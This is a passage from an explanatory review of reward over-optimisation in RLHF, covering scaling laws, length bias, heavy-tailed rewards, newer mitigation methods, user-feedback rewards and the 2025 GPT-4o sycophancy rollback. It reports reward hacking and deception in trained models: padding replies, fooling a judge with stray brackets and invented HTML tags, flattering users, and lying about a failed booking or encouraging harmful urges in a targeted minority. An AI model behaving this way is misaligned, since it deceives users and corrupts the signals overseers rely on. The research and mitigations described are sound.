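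The argument covers only small changes, and Anthropic's researchers inferred from the straight line that most of training stays within that range. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at each distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit of this form for a simplified model in which reply quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. No policy within K nats of the reference model can gain more than σ√(2K) on average, so the limit is 2σ at two nats and 4σ at eight.

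### Measuring the decline

The straight line describes the reward model's score, so it reveals little about quality once the two diverge. To measure both, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. Because the gold model could score any reply, they could see how much of each apparent gain was real.

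They compared PPO, without a KL penalty, with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the reference model's replies that a given reply outscores. That reply wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, so best-of-n makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning replies gives

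KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. It grows slowly, to 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

In both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold reward is zero. The curves' constants, a and b, differ between the methods.

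| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d · (a − b · d) | d · (a − b · ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | d = a / 2b | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The constant a sets the early gains, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

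Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also to over-optimise. A distance at which best-of-n over-optimises may therefore be harmless in reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against the smaller reward model's score rather than KL distance, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

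Larger reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward and slower declines afterwards. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed the same at every size and only b fell. More data also helped. Training a reward model once on four times as much data produced clear gains, while training it four times over on the original dataset changed nothing. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy as the smaller policy's did.

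### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty would improve the results. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but left the gold reward unchanged. It made the policy settle sooner, which had much the same effect on quality as stopping training early. The penalty can still be useful, since a developer without a gold model has to stop training at some point. The researchers warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

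Their curves suggest a larger benefit from Anthropic's practice of collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold reward is higher by b · d · ln k under the fitted formula. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test.

A gold model measures how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not whether those labels reflect what is good for people. If raters prefer flattery, for example, a perfect model of their choices will reward sycophancy.

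Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and related methods. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results well.

### How much data does a given distance need?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

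√min( ln M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to make use of the extra distance. A developer should therefore let the policy move further as data accumulates, but only with the logarithm of the amount. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the limit on the gain by about 41%.

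They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, with 600 million parameters, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. The evidence for taking the square root of ln M is weaker, because ln M alone explained 99.0%, although the square root's advantage was clearer for larger reward models. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

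### Longer replies score higher

One well-documented way for a dialogue model to exploit its reward model is to write longer replies. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used it to score 4,000 replies from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The scores had a strong positive correlation with reply length. If a user says they failed a test, such a reward model could score "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" below a reply that offers the same sympathy and then adds national pass rates, eight tips for the next test and a practice timetable.

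Informative answers are often long, so length can predict quality in the training data even though padding adds nothing. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may also unconsciously take length as a sign of thoroughness. Gao and colleagues had seen the consequence in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

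*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found in three settings that reinforcement learning increased the reward largely by making replies longer. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The paper identified the reward models as the main source of this bias towards length. The evaluations may share the bias, since longer replies evidently did well on them too.

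Subtracting a fixed penalty for each extra word is a crude fix, because the bias may vary with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead uses a small network to learn how the score changes with length. This improved benchmark results with both best-of-n and DPO. *Beyond Reward Hacking* trains the reward model to rely less on length, which worked better than a length penalty.

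Removing one exploit may not reduce over-optimisation. In the study of DPO and related methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not prevent quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

### Why a limit on KL may not be enough

A KL limit restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Replacing a word with a synonym in every reply increases the KL without making the replies better or worse, while a targeted change that adds little KL can alter the policy's behaviour considerably.

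Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the limit on KL divergence can fail completely if the reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. They take the replies that score above some threshold t and raise their combined probability to about 1/t, which adds roughly 1 to the average reward, however high the threshold. The table compares the KL divergence this requires for a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and for a heavy-tailed reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

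| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy-tailed reward | KL, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 5 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 500 nats |

If rewards follow a bell curve, extreme scores are so rare that making them more common soon requires a very large KL divergence from the reference model. With a heavy-tailed reward, the required divergence shrinks towards zero, and a similar construction can make the average reward arbitrarily high. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy gains a large reward without any improvement in quality, while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

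The scores of actual reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A stronger search might find worse errors.

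Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, a weak enough KL penalty allows quality to rise without limit. However, Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. The most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad replies perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but almost all of the highest scores would go to mediocre replies.

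Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound that uses a different measure of distance. It has separate terms for having too few samples, for clipping the KL estimate, and for reward shift, meaning the reward model's errors on text the policy now writes. The last term is

√( E_ref[ (π / π_ref)² ] ) · √( mean squared error on the training data )

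The first factor is the average of the squared probability ratio over the reference model's replies. When all three replies to the driving-test message were possible, the best policy at β = 1 had a KL divergence of 0.68 nats and a factor of 2, so the reward model's typical error could be doubled. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 10 to 1,000 increases the factor from about 3 to 32 but lowers the KL divergence, so the factor shows a danger that the KL divergence does not.

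The bound is a weak guarantee, though, at the distances that RLHF usually covers. The factor is always at least exp(KL/2), which is 148 at 10 nats. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so at that distance a typical error of 0.01 would make the bound larger than the whole range of rewards. They report no experiments that measure the error in practice. Their analysis does support collecting new comparisons of responses similar to those the policy writes, which reduces the first factor directly.

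### Moving the reference model

Several methods published in 2026 change what the KL penalty measures, or replace it. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that PPO's clipping and the KL penalty increasingly conflict as the current policy moves away from the original model. Their method therefore penalises a weighted average of the updated policy's distances from the current policy and the original model, which is equivalent to penalising its distance from a blend of the two. If the original model gives "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" a probability of 5% and the current policy gives it 42%, an equally weighted blend gives it 17%.

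On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a language model judge chose ordinary PPO's replies over the starting model's 81% of the time. When PPO used the double penalty and clipping, the judge chose its replies over the starting model's 90% of the time and over ordinary PPO's 60% of the time.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, test reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, k rounds of this lead to the same best policy as one fixed reference with a penalty coefficient of β/k, but in their experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets worked better than a weaker penalty. On Reddit summaries, resets raised the model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, with a gold reward model as judge.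 Two other models also gained a lot, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

Their explanation is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the reply, such as odd formatting, greatly raises the score. True quality seldom changes so abruptly. Training for long enough between resets lets the policy settle in flatter regions of the reward, where the reward model was more accurate.

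Gradient regularisation directly favours flat regions by subtracting a penalty for the size of the gradient. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software calculates the gradient, shifts the policy's parameters slightly along it and calculates it again. Ackermann and colleagues used this method without a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows win rates against reference replies, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

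| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With a KL penalty and resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| With gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The advantage of gradient regularisation over a KL penalty was greater on school mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge. Without either method, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a similar run, a smaller policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags.

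The mathematical argument relies on continuous actions, but tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A steady preference for longer replies might create such a region, since the score would rise gradually with length instead of jumping.

### Allowing for errors in the reward

Another approach is to assume that the reward model is wrong by some amount and train a policy that performs well despite the error. Standard distributionally robust optimisation maximises the reward under the worst plausible errors, which can make a policy too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward available under the same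 errors.

Suppose the errors in the scores of the three driving-test replies, which are 0, 1 and 3, could add up to as much as 4.5. The standard method then gives each reply a probability of one third, regardless of its score. Minimising regret gives the best-scoring reply a probability of 78%, the second 22% and "OK." zero.

In training, the method adds a small bonus to the reward in GRPO, with no explicit KL penalty. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the standard robust method. Because these are peak values, a developer would still need to know when to stop training.

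Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of each reply's advantage, which determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the reply's features from the group average

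The features are the numbers that the reward model's last layer turns into a score. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose two replies each have an advantage of 0.5, but the first reply's features are at a distance of 1 from the group average and the second's are at a distance of 10. With ε = 0.1, the first reply has a Δ of 0.5/1 = 0.5 and keeps 80% of its advantage. The second has a Δ of 0.5/10 = 0.05, so its weight is −1 and training makes it less likely instead of more.

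SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings and barely increased training time. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary GRPO reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%. The exception was summarisation with a model of the same size, where SignCert-PO scored 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for GRPO and 78.3% for a method that changes how the reward model is trained.

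With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, stopping GRPO early would not have matched SignCert-PO. GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, below SignCert-PO's final level. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty coefficient β to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both methods.

The apparent size of these improvements depends heavily on the baseline. Ono and colleagues report that the same Pythia model had a win rate on Reddit summaries of 21.0% with GRPO and 60.0% with SignCert-PO. Ackermann and colleagues, using the same gold reward model, got 62.2% from GRPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty. The two training setups may differ in other ways, but a well-chosen β might have closed much of the gap.

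## Can feedback from ordinary users serve as the reward?

Most of the reward models described so far learned from paid raters or from language models that replaced them. A deployed chatbot also gets feedback from its users through their votes on replies, requests for new ones, complaints, and whether they return the next day. This feedback costs little to collect, and it comes from people who know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's contractors often had to guess. The 2019 chatbots learned from users' reactions in tens of thousands of exchanges, and popular services can now collect millions.

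### Engagement as a reward

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on what the app's users did after each reply. They used the reward models for best-of-N sampling with four candidates, rather than for reinforcement learning. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels.

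One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The researchers gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the results relative to the version without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
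|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points. The version with the longest conversations did the least to bring people back, so conversation length was a poor stand-in even for the company's own goal. Jaques and colleagues had also dropped conversation length from their reward in 2020.

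Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars 84% of the time, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. This fits Hancock and colleagues' 2019 finding that users' reactions are more useful for identifying bad replies than excellent ones.

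### Hearts as a reward

Meta has tested reinforcement learning on reactions from a much larger service. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation does not show that a chatbot trained to earn hearts would keep more users.

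Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The researchers therefore built a training set of a million replies, 10% of which had hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which replies would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with three reward models and a KL penalty. The helpfulness and safety rewards, trained on annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The Love reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version of the policy. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

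| Weight on the Love reward | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are real but small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. For the lower weight, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from less than 1% to 19%. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions.

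The goodbyes are a case of over-optimisation. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The policy with the highest weight learned to say goodbye repeatedly, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so a user who failed a driving test might be wished a good day instead of being asked what went wrong.

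The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because few people react positively to being refused. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Training on hearts mostly made the policy's tone cheerful, which may be useful, but hearts contain little information about whether an answer is right.

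A later Meta project relied on users' signals less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, but users' signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. The researchers tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They used models that predicted these two signals only to select replies for the policy to imitate.

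In week-long live tests, seven of the eight models released after the launch increased engagement over the baseline, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4%. These tests do not show how much the users' signals contributed. Nie and colleagues say it is an open question how to use these signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

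OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes can favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the shift.

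A made-up example shows how an extra reward based on user votes can favour flattery without being wrong very often. Suppose a user who stalled twice in a driving test blames the examiner for failing them. The primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the vote reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the vote reward is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply leads by 0.4, but at a weight of 0.6 the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy would multiply the reference model's odds of giving the honest reply over the flattering one by about 55 in the first case, and divide them by about 7 in the second.

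Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

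The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error because it measured votes, among other things. A model trained to win votes should do well on such a test whether or not its replies have improved. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem in 2019, when the same contractors supplied the training labels and judged the results.

The episode is still weak evidence about votes. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of votes from that of the other changes, and it noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

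### Do people prefer agreement?

Researchers had already suspected that human feedback encourages sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively.

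To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then tested which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowdworkers were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

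The researchers also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

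Some kinds of sycophancy increased as reinforcement learning optimised Claude 2 against this reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds measured. Human feedback therefore seems to be one of several causes of sycophancy.

The preference for agreement also depends on whom developers ask and what they ask about. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is often appropriate, since many users are right. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

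| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference is weak overall, and in two of the three datasets it is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The exception is Chatbot Arena, the only one whose judgements come from ordinary users rather than recruited annotators. Users may therefore favour unearned agreement more than annotators do, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies.

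Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophancy affects people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. After talking to the sycophantic one, participants felt more certain that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.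 The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, and telling people that the reply came from an AI did not reduce them.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. A reward built from such ratings would favour the chatbot that left people less willing to make amends. The experiments measured intentions immediately after a single reply or conversation, not what people later did. They also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

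Votes from a deployed assistant give similar results. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. Some users, for example, asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average. Few people vote, and the researchers could not see what happened afterwards, so some of these users may have had good reason to be satisfied.

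### Manipulation of a small minority

A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit weaknesses that only a few users have. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on votes from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad. The policy behaved well at first in nearly all the test situations, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

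In one scenario, users asked for help with a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed. They gave poor ratings when the policy admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged them. When only 2% of users rated encouragement well, the policy learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged only them.

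A policy earns more reward if it adapts its replies to each user. Suppose 98% of users reward sound advice and 2% reward encouragement. A policy that always gives sound advice earns 0.98 on average and one that always encourages earns 0.02, but one that gives each group what it rewards earns 1. This behaviour is also hard to notice in averages. If a reply's probability rises from 0.001 to 1, the KL divergence in that conversation is 6.9 nats, but if this happens in 2% of conversations, the average rises by only 0.14 nats. In the experiments, scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change when 2% of users were exploitable.

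Real users may be less predictable than simulated ones, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. Paid raters offer some protection against a policy tailoring its behaviour to individuals, because the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

### Learning from what users write next

A vote only rates a reply as good or bad, but the user may explain in their next message what was wrong with it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their method for using these messages Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

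| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

More than a quarter of messages contained some kind of correction, which makes corrections a far richer source of feedback than hearts. After the fifth turn, corrections made up 83% of messages.

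In the first version of RLHI, a language model rewrites the reply to address the user's correction. For example, if the user who failed a driving test answers "Thanks, but how soon can I take it again?", the model rewrites its sympathetic reply to include the waiting period. The rewrite and the original become the chosen and rejected replies in a DPO pair. This method needs only an ordinary complaint, whereas Hancock and colleagues had asked dissatisfied users to supply the better answer themselves.

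Many requests receive no correction, so the second version uses the person's history. A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short profile, which might include a preference for statistics and concrete evidence. The policy then writes 64 replies to a request, an existing reward model scores them using the profile, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. The first version also includes the profile in training.

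User profiles address a weakness of ordinary reward models, which apply the majority's preference to everyone. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer detailed replies and 36% concise ones, so giving everyone the same style would suit many people badly.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both ways and tested it on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as each user, chose between the new reply and ChatGPT's original. The table shows how often o3 chose the new reply.

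| Training | Without a profile in the prompt | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites that ignore the user's correction | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Reward model without profiles | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| RLHI with rewrites based on corrections | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| RLHI with a reward model that sees profiles | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Training on the same kind of requests without corrections or profiles produced most of the improvement, raising the score by about 14 or 15 points. RLHI added another 3 to 8. In a small study, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons. On two standard tests of general instruction-following, a reward model with profiles did about as well as one without.

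The user messages in these experiments came from real people, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The users' corrections had originally referred to ChatGPT's replies. A separate experiment on reasoning used simulated users, who pointed to the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems without giving the answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the mistakes were because people had already marked them, but real users often could not find mistakes themselves.

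### Which safeguards have been tested?

Filtering made the largest difference in RLHI. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Rewriting improved the result by about 23 points with this filter and by only 2.5 without it. They used users' messages to find what to change, but still relied on a conventional reward model to judge whether the change was an improvement, so user feedback in this form supplements judgements of quality rather than replacing them.

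Filtering was less reliable against manipulation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the policy stopped lying about the failed booking and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, which the filter found harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve scores on safety tests, so it could have made a harmful model look safe.

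The experiments with hearts showed that a low weight on users' signals limits the damage. Han and colleagues also tried to remove examples that taught the reward model to give refusals low scores, but had little success and relied on the separate safety reward instead. They suggest, but have not tested, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good.

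Replacing users with a language model as the judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on rubrics that emphasised values chosen because they might lead a judge to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained on rubrics that played these values down. They also found a risk in personalisation. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. RLHI trains and runs models with such profiles, and its main evaluation rewards replies that fit them.

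Profiles also raise privacy concerns because they condense a person's past conversations into a description of that person. Hearts were most common in some of the most personal uses, such as companionship. Chai Research anonymised the conversations behind its reward models before publishing them, but a long private conversation can identify someone even without a name. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work.

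A reward for long-term satisfaction might avoid some of the errors of instant votes, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Such a reward is harder to learn from, because whether someone returns next week depends on many replies and on much else. A user's return also doesn't prove that the replies helped. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received sycophantic replies were 13% more inclined to come back for advice on similar questions.

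## Can the reward cover a whole conversation?

The reward in standard RLHF covers a single reply, given the conversation so far. It can therefore undervalue a clarifying question, which helps the user little until they answer it.

Suppose the user who failed a driving test asks for a practice plan. The assistant can send a general plan immediately, which scores 0.6, or ask what went wrong. The question scores 0.3 because it contains no plan, but three turns later it leads to a plan for avoiding stalls that scores 0.9. If the reward is the score of the next reply, the general plan earns 0.3 more. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy's odds of sending the plan rather than asking the question are then e³, or about 20, times the reference model's. If the reward is the score at the end of the conversation, asking the question earns 0.3 more. Ignoring penalties on later turns, the best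 policy's odds of asking the question rather than sending the plan are then about 20 times the reference model's.

Adding up the scores of all the replies would also favour the question, by 1.2 to 0.6. But three pointless questions in a row would total 0.9 and also beat the plan, so most methods score the conversation as a whole. With discounting, the final 0.9 outweighs the immediate 0.6 only if a reward keeps at least about 87% of its value with each turn of delay. The factor of 0.5 in Way Off-Policy learning, even if applied only once per turn, would shrink 0.9 to 0.11.

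### Why several turns are harder than one

A single score for a conversation does not show which replies earned it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) argues that raters cannot solve this by judging each turn. Whether a chatbot should answer or ask for details depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it, which a rater judging a single turn has not seen.

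The result also depends on the user, whose replies the model does not control. If the result is worth 0.3 when a user ignores the model's question, asking is better than answering only when more than half of users respond.

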